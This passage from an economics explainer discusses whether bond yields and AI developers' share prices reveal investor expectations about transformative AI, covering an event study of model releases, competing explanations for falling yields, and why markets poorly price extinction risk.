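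Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Over a shorter window of 15 trading days either side, chance would produce such a result about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. Over the full window, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events such as the arrival of general AI. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The only clear fall in yields came around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress, which is the opposite of what the interest-rate argument seems to imply.

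In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that chance would have fallen by 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to see at least a 2.9 percent yearly chance of such an outcome in late 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-year real yield of 1.6 percent.

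Changing fears of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. But around the releases, that ratio moved for bonds with nine or more years to maturity.

Economists have offered several other explanations:

- AI could enrich shareholders while making the people who buy safe bonds poorer, so that they save more. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.
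- The gains could go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth could make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest. But Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the price of insurance against an American default.
- Investors could regard AI as a source of risk and buy government bonds for safety. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* makes this argument. On one day in October 2026, an AI scare pushed ten-year yields down by 0.09 points despite bad news on inflation, according to Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*.

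*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of models whose developers kept the weights private, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. If investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves, the first two explanations become more plausible.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which followed an earlier version of the study, answered its title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude nearly the opposite, that investors do take large effects from AI seriously. The data support this conclusion to the extent that something about the releases seems to have moved a huge market, but they do not show whether investors expected more growth, less growth or more danger.

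### Should believers in doom be trading?

Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-founded the Marginal Revolution blog, has challenged people who expect AI to destroy humanity to trade on that belief. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) presented Chow and colleagues' interest-rate argument soon after it appeared. In that first version, they thought low rates could mean either that advanced AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong about it.

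Markets usually correct a wrong price because investors who notice it can profit by trading on it. Suppose an investor borrows $1 million of 30-year inflation-protected bonds that pay everything at maturity, and sells them. If the bonds' yield rises from 3 to 4 percent, their price falls by about a quarter, and the investor can buy them back for about $250,000 less. But the investor benefits only if other people come to fear a catastrophe while there is still time to spend the money. If they stay calm until it happens, the investor pays to hold the position for years without making a profit.

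Traders therefore have much less reason to correct the price of extinction risk than the price of an ordinary risk. But someone who correctly predicts explosive growth will be alive to take the profit, even if an extra dollar is worth less by then. So low yields are better evidence against imminent explosive growth than against imminent extinction.

Cowen's challenge is stronger when applied to people's own savings, because saving less doesn't require a clever trade. Suppose someone believes there is a 5 percent chance of extinction every year. If they save $1,000 for 30 years at 3 percent, they will have about $2,430 but only a 21 percent chance of being alive to spend it, so the saving is worth about $520 on average. A believer who keeps paying into a pension as usual may be less certain than they sound, or may want to be prepared in case they are wrong. Either way, their contributions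 are evidence about their own confidence rather than about the danger from AI.

### What share prices leave out

A share price reflects only outcomes in which someone can collect, so high share prices do not show that investors see little danger in AI. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion even though the company had warned of existential risk in its prospectus.

Suppose a developer will be worth $2 trillion if humanity survives, and the chance of extinction is 1 percent. Ignoring discounting, its shares are worth $1.98 trillion. The developer then adopts a faster plan that would make it worth $2.5 trillion but raises the chance of extinction to 5 percent. Its shares rise 20 percent, to $2.375 trillion, although the plan has made extinction five times as likely.

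Most investors would lose from this plan even in purely financial terms. Someone with $100,000 of investments, including $1,000 in the developer, would gain $200 on those shares but lose about $4,000 on the rest, because extinction would make those other investments worthless. Selling the developer's shares would not stop the plan or protect the other investments. Moving the money into government bonds would not help, since extinction would wipe those out too.

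Share prices are also a poor guide to whether investors expect AI to turn out well. Chow and colleagues point out that the profits from AI might go to companies that are not yet listed, or that governments might seize them. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. Investors who fear losing their jobs to AI might even pay more for AI shares, if they expect the shares to do well when that happens. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the American stock market or in Nvidia, the chipmaker, around the model releases.

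A catastrophe that ruined a developer but left most people alive would be different, because investors could avoid part of the loss by holding other assets. The danger should then lower the developer's share price, but only to account for losses that shareholders would bear. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 billion. If the disaster would bankrupt a developer worth $1.75 trillion, the risk should reduce the value of its shares by about $17.5 billion. The share price would not reflect the other $82.5 billion of expected losses, which would fall on people outside the company.
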